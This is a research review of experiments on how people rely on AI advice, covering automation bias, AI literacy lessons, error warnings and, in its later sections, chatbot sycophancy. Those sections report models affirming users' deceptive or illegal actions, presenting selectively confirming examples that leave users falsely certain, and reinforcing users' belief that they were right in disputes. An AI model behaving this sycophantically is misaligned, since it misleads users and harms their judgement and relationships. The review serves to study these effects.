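Before chatbots became common, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether knowing about AI affects how people take its advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the recommendation was right, and combined each person's knowledge of AI, experience with it and general familiarity into one index.

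People at the bottom of the index changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a case of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know. In their view, beginners avoid AI, people with some background rely on it too much, and those with the most background rely on it about the right amount.

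The curve alone can't show that, because it combines switches toward right advice with switches toward wrong advice. The 16% could come from people who chose well or from people who were stubborn. Horowitz and Kahn also looked at switches that either corrected a mistake or introduced one, among people who had done badly in the practice rounds. The share that corrected a mistake rose from about half to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that people with more AI background switched somewhat selectively, but the measure leaves out right advice that people ignored.

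The knowledge part of the index is also based on two quiz questions, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 people answered both correctly. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve that Horowitz and Kahn chose to fit.

In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original study. The cadets scored about twice as high on AI knowledge. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans (a net −7%), while more of the comparison group agreed than disagreed (+27%). The cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time, about half as often as the comparison group (11.6%).

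Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets had better-calibrated trust, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52% for the public. With two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets' knowledge of aircraft, or the care they took, could explain the difference even if their beliefs about AI had no effect. The public also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became part of ordinary life in between.

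Kahn and colleagues also stress that cadets switched more often when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone "extensive testing and training" (8.5% against 4.6%). The public hardly reacted to this description. In this experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so responding to it couldn't make anyone more accurate, though responding to evidence of testing is generally sensible.

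### Beliefs learned from an assistant's record

Users can also form a belief about a particular assistant by working with it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well they do this. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The fifth conversation showed how much influence the model still had.

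When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the consistently right model persuaded participants 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48%, but Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

Because the researchers assigned the records at random, the experiment gives better evidence of cause than a correlation between literacy and behaviour. It doesn't measure the belief through which the record affects decisions, though the obvious candidate is a general belief about the assistant's accuracy. Such a belief seems to change how readily people accept anything the assistant argues for. Participants showed little ability to tell true arguments from false ones. Arguing for the truth gave the model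 an advantage only when participants had already been very confident in their own answer.

Participants also relied heavily on the model from the start and pulled back only when they saw evidence of errors. Outside such experiments, users often have to look for that evidence themselves. In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants could learn about the chatbot's errors only by checking, and the most trusting participants rarely checked.

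### What conversation logs and field studies add

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in people's behaviour while they worked. Their 77 participants used a GPT-4 chatbot to rank survival items, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers planted plausible false information in the chatbot's responses and used a browser extension to record clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. They grouped similar sequences of actions and compared the groups by how much of the false information ended up in participants' final work.

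Participants who adopted less of the false information tended to read the task carefully first and to edit text after pasting it. Those who adopted more often skipped reading the task, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's response. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions but adopted the false information anyway. They had become skeptical and tried to check the information, but they checked it with the chatbot that had supplied it, so their overreliance came from a failure late in the process.

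These results cover only wrong output, so a participant who ignored the chatbot altogether would look like an ideal user. Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot and warned that their pay might be reduced if they didn't take the work seriously, which may have encouraged copying. They asked about trust and strategies only after the tasks. Careful reading could come from a belief that chatbots make things up, but conscientious people would probably read carefully whatever they believed.

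Field studies observe people doing their own work. In the quiz study by Zheng and colleagues in autumn 2023, students in science, mathematics and economics courses were given access to ChatGPT for half an hour in place of their usual peer tutors. They didn't rely on it much. Of the 216 students, 34 didn't use it on any problem, and many of the others couldn't get useful help from it. Students who started badly often continued to do badly on later problems.

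Zheng and colleagues suggest that students relied little on ChatGPT because they had little experience with it and trusted their instructors and peers more. Both explanations are plausible, but the logs aren't enough to confirm either. A student who ignored a correct response may have doubted ChatGPT, failed to understand the response or wanted to solve the problem alone. ChatGPT was also new to most of the students, so their low reliance may not be typical of students now.

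*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) uses the largest collection of real conversations. It examines 489,283 chatbot responses and the message each user sent next, from two public datasets recorded between 2023 and 2025. A language model sorted the users' messages into accepting (going on without objection), checking (asking for a source or confirmation) and challenging (disputing the answer). Of the 368,644 messages that followed a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% were checks or challenges. A human reviewer read samples of these and found that 89% of the check labels and 92% of the challenge labels were correct. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

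About 32% of the chatbots' responses mentioned research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address, so users had few ways to inspect the evidence. Users tended to do more checking and challenging when responses mentioned an authority or expressed uncertainty. They may have been reacting to this language, or chatbots may use it more on questions that people dispute anyway.

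Checks and challenges were concentrated in certain conversations, which resembles Yazan and colleagues' finding that some people always check and others never do. Users can also check or challenge more in a conversation because of its topic or because the chatbot keeps making mistakes. Biswas and Lin didn't establish which responses were right, so the 28.7% can't be divided into justified and unjustified doubts.

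The logs contain even less information about beliefs. A user who asks "What is your source?" may think that chatbots invent references, or may just need one to cite. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure also counts as checking. A user who knows that chatbots invent references may look one up in a library catalogue, find it and continue the conversation, which Biswas and Lin's method would count as accepting. If the reference does not exist and the user closes the chat, the response has no next message and drops out of the data.

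## Experiments that teach or warn users about errors

Giving a warning or lesson to a random half of the participants provides better evidence of its effect on reliance than comparing people who already hold different beliefs. Few of these experiments measured whether the message changed what people believed, so the evidence about why it works is weaker. A warning can work without changing beliefs, by reminding people of something they already knew.

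### General warnings

Organisations that offer chatbots depend heavily on general warnings, which are easy to add without knowing where the model fails. The standard warning is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favour of the diagnosis they hadn't chosen, and could change their answer. Students who saw the warning changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

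Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could lower their trust almost no further. The students did give its advice only about half the average weight that people gave advice in earlier experiments. But the result is also imprecise, and the confidence interval includes both a halving and a more than doubling of the odds of a change after the warning. Each case deliberately included signs of both diagnoses, so the advice was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, and the experiment cannot show whether anyone became more selective about following it.

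Bo and colleagues tested a reminder with advice that was clearly right or wrong, and found some benefit. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know the person's full situation. When advice on the law school admission questions differed from people's first answers, those without the reminder adopted 56% of the wrong advice and 66% of the right advice, while those with it adopted 44% and 71%. These rates correspond to a rise in d' from about 0.3 to 0.7, so the reminder group seems to have been better at telling right advice from wrong, as well as more careful.

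The evidence for such a large effect from one sentence is weak. Each participant answered only two of these questions, and Bo and colleagues compared three interventions on two tasks, so one result with a p-value of 0.04 could easily be luck. The reminder didn't clearly make people more selective when they estimated the number of beans in a jar. People who saw it adopted 21% of the bad advice almost completely, against 32% for those who didn't, but they also adopted somewhat less of the good advice that fully (39% against 47%), though this second difference could be chance. Bo and colleagues also expect the effect to fade as people get used to seeing the same sentence.

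Blanchard and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. The results for the reminder don't fit that description well, because people who saw the reminder did not rate the advice as significantly less accurate afterwards but seem to have used the advice better on the admission questions.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested an "inoculation", a message designed to lower people's trust in AI-generated information before they encounter any. Participants read a misleading article written by an AI, and the researchers measured how much it influenced their reasoning. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, the inoculation lowered trust in AI as a source but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. An earlier version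 of the paper describes two experiments with 1,223 people in total, so the lack of a significant reduction probably wasn't just due to a small sample.

Debunking the article afterwards did reduce its influence, according to the Royal Society's press release on the study. A debunking identifies the false claim, so readers don't have to find it themselves. But someone must already have found the error, and a person using a chatbot alone rarely has that help.

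General warnings can still make people's judgements more selective. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) showed 419 people 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six included a subtle invention and six a blatant one. For the question of what colour the sun is when viewed from space, the true answer was white, the subtle invention was pale violet and the blatant one was neon green. For about half of the participants, each answer came with a warning that it might be inaccurate.

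On a five-point scale, the warning lowered the average accuracy rating from 2.56 to 2.30 for blatant inventions and from 3.29 to 3.13 for subtle ones. Ratings of true answers stayed at about 4. The warning may have encouraged people to act on doubts they already had, such as doubts about a neon green sun. If so, it would help less with a made-up dissertation title, which most readers have no reason to doubt. People who saw the warning also clicked "dislike" more often on inventions, but it hardly affected how often they clicked "like" or "share". Nahar and colleagues measured ratings rather than reliance, and participants did not have to use the answers for anything.

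Blanchard and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, an organisation may warn users about errors while advertising its chatbot as reliable, and the advertising could cancel the effect of the warning.

### Warnings that give an error rate

A slightly more specific warning gives the system's error rate. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in the first of three experiments with a fictitious medical AI, which was an image classifier and not a language model. Participants used a simple rule to judge whether a tissue sample was diseased, based on whether it had more dark or more light cells. The AI recommended an answer for each of the first 60 images, and then participants classified 25 more without it. The AI's recommendations were wrong for the 10 images with one particular mix of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light, and right for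 the other 50.

In the first experiment, each of 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third experiment also included people who read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows how often people misclassified the mix of colours that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

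| | Read about errors | Read "80% correct" | Read neither | Never had the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1, with the AI** | 13% | 20% | 29% | |
| **Experiment 1, afterwards** | 7% | 13% | 19% | |
| **Experiment 2, with the AI** | 17% | | 30% | |
| **Experiment 2, afterwards** | 14% | | 28% | |
| **Experiment 3, with the AI** | 32% | | 35% | 4% |
| **Experiment 3, afterwards** | 15% | | 24% | 6% |

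Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to tell people how often a system is wrong than how often it is right. Only their first experiment compared the two, and the groups did not differ significantly. The group that read about the 20% error rate made significantly fewer mistakes than the group that read nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted images.

The general warning cut mistakes by almost half in the second experiment. In the third, the same wording made almost no difference while people had the AI's help. Vicente and Matute argue that it still helped people stop copying the AI's error once that help ended. Their evidence is that the unwarned group then did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did about as well as those people. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the third experiment is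 weak support for the warning.

Where a warning helped, it helped selectively. In the first experiment, people who read about errors made no more mistakes than the others on images that the AI got right. Being selective was easier here than it usually is with a chatbot, because people could judge the colours for themselves. People who worked without the AI misclassified only 4% of the images that it got wrong, so a warning only had to make people look carefully.

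More accurate beliefs about the error rate don't explain the messages' benefit. The AI was wrong about 17% of the time. At the end of the first experiment, people estimated 22% if they had read nothing about its accuracy, 27% if they had read about errors, and 35% if they had read that it was 80% correct. The group that had read nothing had the best estimate but followed wrong advice most often. The most useful belief would have been that the AI fails on one particular mix of colours, but none of the messages mentioned this.

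### Lessons about how models work and fail

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a lesson that took students about four minutes to read. It explained that ChatGPT predicts the next word, gave advice on writing prompts, and showed examples of invented facts and of errors in mathematics and logic. It also warned that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong.

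Nineteen Estonian students in their last year of school read this lesson, and 17 read only a short introduction to ChatGPT. All 36 then worked on eight math puzzles. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and students decided whether to use it. Four of the solutions were right and four were wrong.

Students who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rejected 36.8% of the right solutions, compared with 19.1%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). The lesson therefore seems to have made students more suspicious of solutions in general, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

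The paper's title is too strong for a study of 36 students. The 95% confidence interval for the lesson's effect on overreliance, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because aversion should have reduced overreliance too. But overreliance did fall slightly, and the data are compatible with a fall as large as the fall in students' acceptance of correct solutions.

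It isn't clear which beliefs the lesson changed, because students only rated how much better informed they felt after reading, and nobody tested what they had learned. Those who read the full lesson gave higher ratings for how ChatGPT works (3.37 against 2.77 out of 4) and how to use it wisely (3.42 against 2.77), but not reliably for its limitations (2.95 against 2.77). Puppart and Aru suggest that students may already have known about the limitations.

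The lesson also didn't suit the test well. It advised students to ask ChatGPT the same question several times, which they couldn't do with a screenshot. It rightly named mathematics and logic as areas where ChatGPT makes errors, but all eight puzzles were of that kind, so this warning gave students equal reason to doubt every answer.

Students had to follow ChatGPT's working to tell the right solutions from the wrong ones. Some of its errors were easy to see, but more than half of the students accepted a solution that gave an object a weight of −200 grams, and more than half accepted one that gave someone an age of 6 when the puzzle allowed only 3, 8, 12 and 14.

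Students who took longer over wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru interpret as a sign that overreliance comes from quick thinking. However, students who took longer over correct solutions also rejected more of them, so slowing students down might not make them more selective.

A longer lesson that included practice had more encouraging results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, ran a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Pupils learned how language models generate text and why their answers can be wrong, and discussed common problems in those answers. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

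Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The workshop pupils accepted fewer of these incomplete prompts (51.5% against 66.7%). When they accepted one, they were more likely to ask a follow-up question (59.2% against 27.9%). Their final answers also scored slightly higher (11.4 against 10.3 out of 20).

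Workshop pupils also seemed better at judging the chatbot's answers. Pupils in both groups judged more accurately whether an answer was correct when the prompt was well specified, and the difference was larger among workshop pupils. Clerc and colleagues interpret this as more accurate judgement, but they did not collect the conversations, so they couldn't check each pupil's judgement against the answer that pupil received.

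The workshop's effects are less certain than those of a randomised lesson. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so the classes may already have differed in scientific ability or in how their teachers used chatbots. The analysis accounts for repeated answers from the same pupil, but not for similarities between pupils in the same class. The comparison of follow-up questions covers only underspecified prompts, so the workshop may have taught pupils to ask more questions whether or not they needed to.

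Workshop pupils' questionnaire answers about AI, including how reliable they thought ChatGPT was, shifted only slightly. Across all pupils, these answers had almost no correlation with final scores (0.01) and did not reliably predict how pupils used the chatbot. The workshop may have taught pupils a routine for working with a chatbot without much changing their general opinion of it.

### Why the two lessons had different results

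The table compares the two lessons. For the reading lesson, d' is calculated from the group averages, while Clerc and colleagues calculated it for each pupil and then averaged the results.

| | Reading lesson | Its control group | Workshop | Its control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted right solutions or well-specified prompts** | 63.2% | 80.9% | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| **Accepted wrong solutions or underspecified prompts** | 48.7% | 55.9% | 51.5% | 66.7% |
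| **d'** | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

Part of the difference may come from sample size. Workshop pupils accepted about 15 percentage points fewer underspecified prompts than the control group, and the reading lesson experiment could have missed an effect that large on overreliance. The workshop's effect was larger on underspecified prompts than on well-specified ones, but this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.23), and so could the difference in d' (p = 0.15). So neither study is good evidence that a lesson makes people better at telling good output or prompts from bad.

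Practice may also matter, since workshop pupils made predictions and immediately saw whether they were right, while the Estonian students only read about other people's examples. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people adjusted well to a model's record only when they learned the correct answers. Feedback during a lesson could help in the same way. But the workshop was also far longer than the text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of practice from that of time.

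The studies also measured different outcomes. Pupils had the full science problem in front of them, so they could compare it with the prompt and notice what was missing. Students had to follow the argument, and perhaps solve the puzzle themselves, to find an error in a mathematical solution. A pupil who rejects an underspecified prompt can also succeed more easily, by writing a better one. Accepting the underspecified prompt isn't overreliance in the usual sense, because the pupil can still reject the answer. The workshop may have improved how pupils ask questions without making them better at spotting a convincing wrong answer.

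Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Even short texts can apparently help on some tasks, so a lesson's length alone doesn't explain the mixed results.

Wrong advice can still mislead people after much longer training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors inserted. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

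Some of that difference could have appeared even if the physicians had rejected every error, because the other group had correct suggestions. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown how much harm the wrong advice did. All 44 physicians had also taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped them. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, has the same limitation because all 72 of its physicians had AI training.

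### Telling people where a model fails

Some lessons aim to change how people use a chatbot for particular kinds of question. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* reports a randomised trial of two short lessons, an animation and a set of images, about asking ChatGPT health questions. The 592 participants were Australian adults without a university education who had recently used ChatGPT. They rated how likely they were to ask it lower-risk questions and higher-risk ones that would normally need a clinician's interpretation.

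For the higher-risk questions, the average intention to ask ChatGPT was 3.12 out of 5 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. The lessons also improved people's knowledge of ChatGPT and lowered their trust in its answers, but had no detectable effect on their intention to ask it the lower-risk questions. This selective effect is what one would hope for from a conditional belief.

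This shows that participants were selective about kinds of question, but not whether they would accept right answers and reject wrong ones, because they saw no answers. They may not act on their stated intentions. The lessons could also have made them think more about the consequences of a mistake than about how likely ChatGPT was to make one.

Whether people should avoid asking a chatbot such questions depends on how well they would do with its help. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. People who used one of three language models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people using their usual resources. The models alone did so 94.9% of the time. People who avoided those models would have lost little, but teaching people not to ask such questions could cause underreliance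 on a product that helped users more.

Earlier evidence for teaching people where a system fails comes from Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who in 2023 gave some participants descriptions of patterns in an AI system's failures. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three domains. This tests conditional beliefs more directly than a general AI lesson, because participants learn which cases deserve attention. Puppart and Aru cite a similar 2021 result from Chiang and Yin, who found that a short warning about an AI system's weaker performance on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance.

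Blanchard and colleagues' review includes no comparable test of failure descriptions with a language model. In the closest study in their table, researchers trained consultants to write prompts and then observed their work on tasks within and beyond the AI's abilities. But learning to write better prompts isn't the same as learning where the model fails. Blanchard and colleagues also take this study as a sign that even experts may struggle to recognise the tasks an AI does badly.

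Failure descriptions may be harder to write for chatbots than for a system with one narrow task. Vicente and Matute's fictitious AI failed on every image with a certain mix of colours, so a single sentence could have described all its errors. But a chatbot may invent one reference and get the next one right. A description can still help if it identifies a kind of answer that is wrong much more often than others, but someone has to revise it as the chatbot changes.

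Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies they reviewed, and that more targeted cues about where AI systems fail look promising. The evidence for targeted cues is still limited. Besides Cabrera and colleagues' work, they cite Steyvers and colleagues' finding that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's confidence. But such wording helps people assess a particular answer and doesn't teach them where to expect errors. Blanchard and colleagues also suggest that failure descriptions may help people find errors when they check, while links to sources may make checking easier, but the reviewed studies did not compare these effects.

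They also caution that none of the studies varied the category of content. Some, for example, used only medical questions, with no less risky subject for comparison. If participants checked carefully, the researchers couldn't tell whether they did so because the questions were medical or would have checked answers on any subject.

A better experiment would randomly divide participants into three groups. It would tell the first that a chatbot often invents references, the second only that it makes mistakes, and the third nothing. All three groups would then see correct and incorrect examples of both references and other claims. If people acted on the specific belief, the first group would check or reject more references than the second, but not more of the other claims. The first group might also reject more genuine references. To find out whether the warning does more good than harm, the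 researchers would therefore need to include invented references about as often as the chatbot produces them.

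## Experiments that tell users about sycophancy

Du et al. (2025) observe that computer scientists often conflate sycophancy with hallucination, but a belief that protects users from one may not help with the other. A user who suspects that a chatbot invented a reference can look it up, but a user who describes a quarrel with a friend and is told they did nothing wrong has no similar source to check.

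A sycophantic answer depends on the user's own view, whereas a model can invent the same dissertation title for anyone who asks. If two friends each describe their quarrel from their own side, a chatbot may tell both that they were right. Often nobody can say which of them it misled, because the question has no agreed answer. The error also looks like confirmation. People normally have reason to be more confident when a second person considers a problem and reaches the same conclusion, and few become suspicious of an answer because it matches what they already thought.

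### How true examples can mislead a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that sycophancy can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly and has no wish for flattery. They imagine a person who has seen some data, d₀, and is considering several hypotheses about what produced it. The person picks one hypothesis, h*, with a probability equal to their belief in it, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot responds with a new piece of data, d₁, and the person updates their belief in every hypothesis h by Bayes' rule:

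p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

The new belief in a hypothesis is proportional to the old belief multiplied by how strongly the hypothesis predicted the new data. An unbiased chatbot draws d₁ from the true process, and over many rounds the person's beliefs settle on the truth if it is among the hypotheses. A sycophantic chatbot draws d₁ from what h* would produce, but the person doesn't know this and updates as if the data were unbiased.

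Suppose someone sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to find the rule behind them. They think there is an 80% chance that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and a 20% chance that it is "any even numbers", which is the true rule. If 100 sequences fit the true rule and ten of those fit the narrower one, a random draw has a 1 in 10 chance of producing 8-10-12 under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the true one. If a sycophantic chatbot presents 8-10-12 and the person treats it as a random draw, their odds in favour of the narrow rule rise from 4:1 to 40:1, making them 98% sure of a wrong answer. An unbiased chatbot would have had a 90% chance of presenting a sequence that rules out the narrow rule, such as 2-8-14.

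Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over the hypotheses people might state, belief in each hypothesis does not change. In the example, 80 of 100 people would state the narrow rule and receive a sequence that fits it. The other 20 would state the true rule and receive random even numbers, which rule out the narrow rule for 18 of them. So 82 people end up 98% sure of the narrow rule and 18 reject it. Everyone is more certain than before, but the average belief in the narrow rule is still 80%.

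The chatbot in this example never presents anything false. A user who checked each sequence against the rule would find no error, and a study that measured overreliance by counting the wrong answers users accepted would record none.

To test the account, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of this game, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and GPT-5.1 supplied the others.

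| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| **From a list of random even numbers** | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| **To contradict the person's guess** | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| **To fit the person's guess** | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| **Without instructions on choosing** | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions had about the same effect as the one Batista and Griffiths had told to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to present, and 11.8% found the rule. These low rates are too close to rank, but they don't suggest that praise did more harm than the choice of examples. A user who ignores compliments could therefore still be misled by selective evidence.

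The results for confidence are more reliable than those for discovery. How often people found the rule did not differ significantly between those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed and those whose guesses it contradicted (p = 0.14). In the random group, 16% of participants left before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so the 57-point fall may be somewhat inaccurate. The ordinary chatbot may also have been continuing an obvious pattern, as a person might, rather than being sycophantic.

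Participants learned nothing about how the chatbot chose its examples, so the experiment doesn't test whether such knowledge helps. The arithmetic suggests it would help only partly. A person who is certain that the chatbot picks sequences to fit their guess should ignore 8-10-12 and stay 80% confident in the guess. A person who thinks there is an even chance of this each time should still become 88% confident after one such sequence and 96% after three. Even the first person only avoids false confidence, and to find the rule they would have to ask for a sequence that their guess excludes.

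*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model to study cases in which long conversations leave people dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs. According to the LessWrong essay *The AI remembers you but the governance audit doesn't*, the paper found that an ideal reasoner can still spiral into such beliefs even when they know the chatbot might be sycophantic and it presents only true information. Unlike the ideal reasoner, real people may discount what the chatbot says too little, but they can also close the chat and ask a friend.

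### What sycophantic chatbots do to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when users described deceptive or illegal behavior. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, and more convinced that they were right. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again.

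Sycophancy affects political opinions in a similar way. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports three experiments by Rathje and colleagues. According to Batista and Griffiths, short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. People also tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. Someone who watches for bias as a warning sign would therefore be less cautious with a sycophantic chatbot when they should be more so.

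Sycophancy also does some harm on tasks with right answers. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) found in *Invisible Saboteurs* that sycophantic models misled novices solving technical problems, making it harder for them to correct their misconceptions.

Users' satisfaction with a chatbot is a poor guide to how well it resists pressure to change its answers. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement and two versions instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees. Under repeated pressure, the accurate version was right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the most sycophantic 9%. Nearly 400 people then used one of the four versions to discuss policy questions or get feedback on their emails. They found the accurate version less respectful and satisfying than any of the others, and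 less trustworthy than the default.

Naveed and Fain detected no difference among the four versions in how often people changed their opinions, but with about 50 people per version in the policy discussions, they could have missed a moderate one. They found that people who talked to the accurate version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than people who talked to the ordinary version.

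A very friendly chatbot can seem less authentic when it also agrees with everything, while a more reserved one may gain trust by agreeing. Yu and Rau (2026) found in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* that trust was highest at intermediate levels of validation and fell when validation became excessive. Users may therefore be good at spotting crude sycophancy but still trust a milder form that affects them more.

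Using a sycophantic model can also be better than using none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary model used measurably sycophantic language, but talking to it brought different people's choices closer together on average and made them more accurate where a correct answer existed. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the convergence. The model apparently supplied useful information along with the validation, so a warning that led people to ignore it could leave them worse off, at least on questions like these.

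### Experiments with warning labels

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling people about sycophancy protects them from it. Lawmakers in California and New York have considered warning labels for chatbots. The 2,610 participants had all been in a dispute similar to one of four examples, such as leaving someone out. They discussed their own dispute over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

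A quarter of the participants saw no label. The rest saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout. The first read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third also warned that this behavior has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives each label's effect as Cohen's d, the difference from the unlabelled group in standard deviations. This is unrelated to d', which measures sensitivity. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and "n.s." means not significant.

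| | AI label | Sycophancy label | Sycophancy and harm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral trust in the chatbot** | n.s. | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| **Trust in its performance** | n.s. | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| **Perceived objectivity** | n.s. | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| **Likelihood of using it again** | n.s. | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| **Feeling understood by it** | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |
| **Belief that one was in the right** | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
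| **Willingness to repair the conflict** | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Both sycophancy labels made people trust the chatbot a little less, see it as slightly less objective and say they were less likely to use it again. Neither label significantly changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may offer "a false sense of protection", because people see the chatbot differently but are still influenced by it.

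That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the results support. The labels lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the first effect is significant, but the two are almost the same size. The harm label barely changed people's willingness to repair the conflict, which is better evidence for a gap between perception and influence.

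Ibrahim and colleagues also decided before the experiment to call a label ineffective only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15. Only two of the six intervals clearly rule that out, both for willingness to repair the conflict. Every participant talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much the sycophancy influenced them. If it had raised people's belief that they were right by 0.3 standard deviations, the data would be compatible with labels removing half of that increase or none of it.

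Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result from Marvel and Ju, who found that warning labels didn't stop sycophantic political discussions from making people overconfident.

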